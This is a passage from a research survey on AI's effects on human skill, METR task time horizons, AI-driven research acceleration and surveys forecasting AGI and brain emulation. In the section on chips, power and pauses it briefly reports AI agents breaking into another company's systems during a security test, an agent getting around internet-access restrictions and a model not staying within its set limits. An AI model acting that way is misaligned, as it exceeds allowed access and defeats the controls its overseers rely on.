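Longer studies are harder to interpret because researchers rarely control who uses AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. A practice style that suggested AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite competitions where AI is banned. The elite programmers may use AI to learn more from their practice, or they may be people who would improve regardless of the tools they used.

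It is less clear whether experts lose skills they already have. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one study of doctors, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. They looked at 19 experienced Polish doctors who search the bowel for growths that can become cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

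In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss among 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 examinations. The less experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after removal was no better than the rate before they had AI. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly. Thirteen doctors are too few to rule out a modest loss, but the trial also provides no evidence that using AI led to lasting improvement. Both studies used specialised image software, so they are weak evidence about the effects of chatbots.

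In 2025 Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported a trial with 194 Harvard physics students, who learned one topic at home with a carefully designed GPT-4 tutor and another in an interactive class. The median gain in test scores was more than twice as large with the tutor. Students took the tests straight after the lessons, so the trial didn't measure how much they still knew a month later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a wider pattern in which people often perform better while using AI but their later unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending heavily on how the interaction between person and AI is designed.

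None of these trials tested whether using AI raises general intelligence. The Harvard students learned physics, so an AI tutor might raise IQ scores about as much as better schooling would, mostly by improving particular skills.

### Programmers at work

Experiments last hours or weeks, but company records can cover years. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. In early 2025 the average active developer made 21.2 a month. By April 2026, when developers were using tools such as Claude Code, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Newer models have since superseded the Claude models available during the study,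 up to Opus 4.6.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. The main estimate by He and colleagues, 1.46 times, compares each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and removes changes that affected all developers in the same month. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the busiest ones may have used it more. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

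The extra code also needed review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so quality did not drop suddenly. But it is hard to tell what people contribute when AI writes most of the code and they approve it without comment.

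The research group Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex and found that, on a small but growing share of days, a single developer produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models estimated how long the work would take, and the developers were probably unusually good at using an AI coding tool because they were building one.

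Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each person who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The effects below are for developers who used all three generations of tools, from early autocomplete to agents that work alone:

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
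|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers with AI write far more code but release only about 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute much of this to the later stages, where people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

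A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the amount of code that AI helps to produce and H the human effort at the next stage, with both starting at 1 and counting equally. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21%, and if A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The real process has several stages, and this 26% cap will rise if AI takes over more of the stages that people do. Total output could then rise a great deal, but the person would contribute less to it.

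### Is a tool that is always at hand part of the mind?

Researchers who take the AI away before testing someone assume that it was never part of that person's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged this assumption in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so what he knows includes what is in the notebook. In their view, a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head still counts when part of it happens outside.

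On this view, testing a programmer without her AI is like testing Otto without his notebook. Engelbart's view of amplified intelligence was similar. AI assistance would then already count as raising many people's intelligence, without surgery or gene editing.

Otto always carries his notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and he wrote the information down because he had already accepted it. Many programmers now have AI at hand almost as constantly, and METR found that some refused to work without it. But a chatbot also produces conclusions that its user has never considered and should not trust automatically. The consultants with GPT-4 did worse on the task that was beyond the model because they relied on it too much.

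Critics also object that an ability is not really yours if a power cut or a company's decision can remove it. Clark and Chalmers answered that brains are unreliable too. Inga can't recall the address while she is asleep, and a head injury could destroy the memory, but it is still hers. Dependence is therefore a matter of degree. The objection is stronger if using the tool leaves people less able without it, as happened to the students who practised with the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot replaced practice that would have taught them something, unlike Otto's notebook, which made up for a memory he had already lost.

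Even if the extended mind thesis is right, it matters whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. A chess player and her computer together play far better than any person in history. But if the computer would play just as well without her, she adds nothing to its play, and calling the two of them her extended mind doesn't make her more intelligent.

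## Measured progress of AI systems

AGI would be able to do nearly all mental work without a human partner, as chess programs already do in chess. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive rely heavily on one graph from METR, which shows the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a well-known forecasting group, calling the graph the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

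### How METR computes a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures task difficulty, not how long the system works, and AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

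p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, so a system that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

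In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using more long tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5. The first four values below come from that work. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to about a fifth.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
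| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. If a system solves nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate falls to half is beyond most of the data. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least reliable, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Adding longer tasks would take a lot of skilled work, with 3,200 hours needed for two people to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours.

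In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

### How far the dates spread

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 estimates put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, are close to four months.

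The difference depends partly on which models and tasks are included. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) used the older set of tasks and got about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On that analysis, the trend overstates how much the models improved early on and understates their recent improvement.

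Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the choice of doubling time makes a difference of more than two years:

| Doubling time | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

Given the uncertainty about Opus 4.6, the date for a year of work could be anywhere from April 2027 to September 2030. These dates assume a 50% success rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, a quarter or less of its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success would therefore add at least two doublings, or six to thirteen months.

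Even a time horizon of a year would not amount to AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the answers. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Two other measures

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. A statistical model jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each AI system's ability, so systems that took different tests can be compared. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts recent growth at 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют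 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Growth of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the later estimates from METR's data. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because both measures depend heavily on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train a model automatically by rewarding correct answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

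ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. By September it was 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Both scores are for systems running in the foundation's standard software. With software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% the same day.

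Such a fast rise suggests that a score near zero is a poor guide to how soon systems will succeed. But the games are short and have a definite goal, so even a perfect score would not show that a system could choose a worthwhile research question or work on it for months.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI progress could speed up further if AI systems do more of the research that improves them. In September 2026 Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers made this estimate after spending 11 weeks inside Anthropic.

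The estimate comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. They would not be surprised if the true overall figure was 1.3 or 3.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. METR is confident that training compute, the amount of calculation used to train models, did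 not start growing faster, but more staff or more experiments could still have contributed.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argues in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is "hard to say exactly how much".

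Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, which is sensible given how badly the programmers in its 2025 trial judged their own speed. Individual speedups also may not shorten a whole project as much, because someone can finish her part much sooner and then have to wait for an experiment to run.

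OpenAI has published more detail about what AI can do without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* compares how often its AI agents completed real research tasks on their own in March and October 2026:

| Human time needed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers may also have changed the tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so the two months are not strictly comparable. In interviews, OpenAI's staff attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents for three months. Those are large sacrifices, but a 12-fold gain in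 productivity would justify far larger ones.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

The economist Tom Cunningham led a September 2026 paper on whether AI research could sustain the intelligence explosion that Good described. Simple arithmetic shows that a single measurement of acceleration isn't enough to settle the question.

Suppose human research produces one unit of improvement a year, and each unit leads to r more because better AI does more of the research. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1. Progress settles at twice its original pace when r is 0.5, and at ten times when r is 0.9. It keeps accelerating without limit only if r is at least 1.

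The doubling that METR found could therefore be the full effect of moderate feedback or an early stage of a much stronger effect. One year of data is too little to tell which. The value of r could also rise as AI takes over more steps of the research, or fall as the easy improvements run out. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks and has little confidence in this conclusion.

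### Benchmarks against real work

AI's time horizons are much shorter on real research tasks than on METR's tasks. Naam estimates from company data that 80% horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Predictions based on the Epoch index and METR's graph are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Part of the gap between benchmark and real-world time horizons arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while someone familiar with the project might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which AI would close in about eight months if horizons doubled every four months. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, the gap will widen, and extrapolating from the benchmark will become less useful for predicting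 when AI can do a researcher's job.

METR's November tests also found weaknesses in models' judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, a serious shortcoming if they are meant to solve the philosophical problems tsvibt has in mind. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes a similar problem with OpenAI's newest model, which solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what its user wants.

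Errors matter more in long projects. If a project has ten steps and AI gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole project without an error only 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do better than this calculation implies, but catching and fixing them is harder when no program can check the answer.

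### Chips, power and pauses

Past progress also depended on rapidly growing investment. Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the US economy. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre uses about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Growth in spending will probably slow well before 2050, and progress will slow with it unless better methods compensate.

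Safety concerns interrupted training several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

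OpenAI had nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, and METR found that progress at Anthropic was twice as fast as before during the same months. Pauses of a few weeks make little difference to extrapolations that already disagree by two years. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. A binding limit on training could delay AGI by much longer than any of the pauses so far, but trends in test scores cannot be used to predict whether governments will impose one.

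## Surveys and forecasting platforms

Trends in test scores give a date for AGI only once someone judges what score would be enough, and brain emulation has no comparable trend. Surveys and forecasting websites collect such judgments from many people. Respondents usually give the year by which they think an event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the survey's median is the middle answer. These medians range from 2027 for AI that could replace AI researchers to 2125 for the emulation of a human brain.

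### What neuroscientists expect of brain emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?*. Of these, 33 had published on how the brain physically stores memories, and the rest had presented work at a large computational neuroscience conference. The researchers asked them by what year someone would have emulated at least one roundworm, one mouse and one human so closely that nobody could tell the emulation's responses from the original's.

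The median respondent gave human emulation a 10% chance of arriving by 2075, 50% by 2125 and 90% by 2200, which implies a chance of less than 10% by 2050. The 2125 date covers any year from about 2110 to 2137, because respondents had to round to the nearest year on a list that went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150.

Schons's optimistic engineering estimate for a human emulation is the late 2040s. That estimate is for a generic brain, whereas the neuroscientists were estimating when a specific individual's brain could be copied. Many of them doubted that such a copy was possible even in theory. Given a preserved brain and recordings from other members of the same species, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation could reproduce the original's long-term memory. The median rose to 62% if recordings from the same brain, made before its preservation, were also available.

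When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists how likely it was that anyone could ever decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% described neither group well. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them. Their own estimates correlated at 0.76 with their guesses about what other neuroscientists would say.

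Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others replied, although the researchers paid them $75 and $20 respectively. The invitation mentioned memory but not emulation, so emulation enthusiasts had no special reason to take part. CryoDAO, a Swiss research association, paid for the survey, and two of its three authors work for organisations that preserve brains or bodies. The funder and these two authors had reason to hope for early dates, so their interests don't explain why the dates are so late.

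### Forecasts of AGI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest survey, which included 1,580 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

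AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The longest time horizons have grown at least 16-fold since then. Many respondents would probably give an earlier date now.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller, more recent survey, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. But 52% said AGI would require a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% must hold that view while also believing that AGI already exists or is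 at most five years away.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting events. The institute questions the same people repeatedly over three years. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If this happens, the median date for it was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

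The website Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can enter and change at any time. In July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), solve a set of language puzzles, do well at school-leaving mathematics and learn an old video game. A more demanding question, with a median forecast of October 2032, adds a longer Turing test, programming problems and a robot that can assemble a model car. Current AI could probably pass most of the easier question's tests, so the 2028 date may partly reflect when forecasters expect someone to try all of them on one system.

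The AI Futures Project has the earliest dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. It also gives a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

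| Who answered | When | Milestone | Median date | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | August–October 2024 | Emulation of a roundworm | about 2045 | 10% by 2035, 90% by 2055 |
| Neuroscientists | August–October 2024 | Emulation of a mouse | about 2065 | 10% by 2045, 90% by 2095 |
| Neuroscientists | August–October 2024 | Emulation of a human | about 2125 | 10% by 2075, 90% by 2200 |
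| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | 10% by 2027 in the 2023 survey |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | 2116 in the 2023 survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 for superforecasters |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters |
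| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |
| Cybernews' researchers | October 2026 | AGI at the level of a well-educated person | 2029–2031 | 22% say it exists, 4% say never |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace all AI researchers | 2027 | Assumes no deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | around the start of 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |

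None of these questions asks when healthy adults will gain general intelligence. Even the emulation question is about copying a brain, not improving it.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions and conditions

Some forecasts differ because they define the event differently. An AI system could replace every AI researcher and still be unable to repair a roof, so the AI Futures Project can expect AI to replace those researchers in 2027 without contradicting someone who expects machines to do every task in 2042. Bloggers and researchers who argue about "timelines" often mean different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi lists several, including the point when people can no longer change the course of events, which could come well before AI has much visible effect on the world.

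But these forecasters must disagree about AI itself, because a stricter definition should give a later date, and sometimes it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, while AI Impacts' covers every task. Yet the institute's experts gave the later date, 2050 compared with 2042, even though they answered more than a year later, after a period of rapid progress. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI to beat the top human experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet its date is more than 20 years earlier than the institute's.

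The institute's 50% date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). Their unconditional 50% date would be later, which widens their disagreement with AI Impacts' respondents.

The AI Futures Project's condition, that nobody slows down, has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push it past that date. The overall chance is then 45%. Lifland and colleagues are calling for such a slowdown, and if one happens, events in 2027 will not show whether their forecast was right.

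### How wording and arithmetic change the answer

In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task and 2098 for machines that can do every occupation. This is the largest gap within a single survey. The two questions seem to mean the same thing, since an occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that different people received the two questions in the previous round, so the conflicting answers don't mean that any individual contradicted herself. Those who received the occupation question also had to estimate when several particular jobs would be automated and think of one that would be among the last. Thinking about specific jobs first, such as surgeon, may have made them less likely to say that machines will soon do everything.

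*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later date for occupations partly to the time economic deployment takes. However, respondents were asked when occupations could be automated, not when employers would have automated them. Language models drafted most of the paper, which people then checked and revised, and this seems to be a mistake they missed. AI Impacts' researchers say they do not know why the gap is so large.

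Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. Researchers can ask for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives within 20 years. The second question tends to produce later dates, although consistent respondents would give equivalent answers to both. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts dates by 10 to 15 years, two to three times the five-year change between AI Impacts' last two surveys. That change is still informative if AI Impacts kept the wording the same, but the date of 2042 itself deserves little confidence.

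The date a survey reports depends partly on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 95%, 50% and 20%. The median is 50%, so the group's 50% date is 2045. The mean is 55%, so using the mean gives an earlier 50% date.

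The Forecasting Research Institute revised an early report after the blogger titotal explained that it had misinterpreted its panel's forecasts. The institute had asked panel members to predict what share of the panel would later choose each description of AI progress, and it treated those shares as probabilities. But a member who was certain that 60% of the panel would call progress rapid would answer 60%, even though her probability that most of the panel would call it rapid would be 100%.

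### Who answers, and what they are good at predicting

About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals where AI Impacts found its respondents. This may have made the median date later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than researchers at the companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on rapid progress.

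Forecasting these technologies can require knowledge outside the forecaster's own field. An AI researcher who estimates when every occupation will be automated is also making a judgment about nursing and plumbing. A neuroscientist who estimates when human brain emulation will arrive has to consider future computing prices and government spending. Even within neuroscience, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found no significant difference between memory specialists and other neuroscientists in their answers about decoding memories, though 33 specialists are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

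Superforecasters have a measured record, but over much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. This is little evidence of how well they can forecast to 2050. On AI, they have recently done worse than the specialists, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Metaculus also rewards accuracy, but someone who forecasts an event for 2032 has to wait years to find out how accurate she was.

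The AI Futures Project's forecasters follow the evidence more closely than most survey respondents and revise their dates as it changes. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

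The forecast for 2027 came less than three months later, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, which implied an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times. Under even the most aggressive version of the model that Lifland and colleagues use, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. They tried several ways of extrapolating from the new data, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods start from the same estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which METR itself considered very uncertain, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

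thezvi thinks forecasters are right to move their dates earlier, but worries that some are going too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that anyone who took the AI companies' earlier statements seriously should have moved their dates months before. On his account, some of the sudden movement in November reflects forecasters catching up with old evidence.

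### Dates for implants and genetic methods

The dates given earlier for an implant in a healthy person (about 2030) and for lab-grown human eggs or sperm (about 2032) came from people developing these technologies. Developers know the technical obstacles better than outsiders, but they have reasons to be hopeful, and a single date doesn't show how uncertain they are. A survey of several laboratories would at least show how far they disagree.

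Researchers often use the Delphi method for questions like this, where there is little data. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a recent Delphi study of the dangers of AI, in which 272 participants gave estimates anonymously, saw how the others had reasoned, and could revise their answers over three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. However, the method can only pool what the participants know, so more rounds will not show which brain signals would improve reasoning if none of them knows.

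Japan has run a national Delphi exercise about every five years since 1971. In recent rounds, experts estimate separately when a technology will be technically possible and when society will use it, roughly the difference between a first demonstration and wide use. Forecasts of intelligence enhancement would need separate dates for more stages, because the first lab-grown human egg could come decades before an adult born through repeated embryo selection. A useful question about implants would require higher scores on several different kinds of reasoning tests with the device on than with it off.

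### What each field assumes about the other

The neuroscientists' and AI researchers' forecasts seem hard to reconcile. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, they could do neuroscientists' work too, and would have 83 years to work on human emulation before the neuroscientists' median date of 2125. Both medians could be right if the main obstacle is something that more and better researchers cannot remove quickly. It is at least as likely that many of the neuroscientists expected AI to develop more slowly or did not think about it. Their survey question did not mention AI, and in 2024 they had less reason to consider it unprompted.

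AI Impacts' respondents estimated when machines would reach certain capabilities, so they did not need to consider whether people would become more intelligent first. An emulated scientist might technically count as a machine that can do a scientist's work, but at the $40,000 an hour that Schons calculates, it would not meet the requirement that it be cheaper than a human worker.

Researchers could connect the two sets of forecasts with a conditional question, such as "If AI can do all of a neuroscientist's work by 2045, when will someone first emulate a human brain?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that betting markets seldom offer such questions because they have to refund everyone if the condition is not met, and because the questions attract fewer customers than sport does. AI forecasting systems would answer them for little money, and one such system won Metaculus's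 seasonal tournament in September 2026. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

An accurate answer to a conditional question can still mislead readers about cause and effect. Forecasters might give an earlier date for brain emulation in a world with early AGI because they expect that world to have cheaper computers, which would help both technologies. To find out how much AI itself would speed up neuroscience, researchers would have to ask forecasters to assume the same computing prices with and without early AGI.

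## Earlier forecasts checked against events

People have been forecasting dates for more intelligent minds since the 1950s. Many of those dates have passed, so the forecasts can be checked, unlike those for 2042 or 2125. The dates forecast for implants and simulated brains have mostly been too early. Those for AI were also too early at first, but since about 2016 many have been too late.

### From Licklider to Vinge

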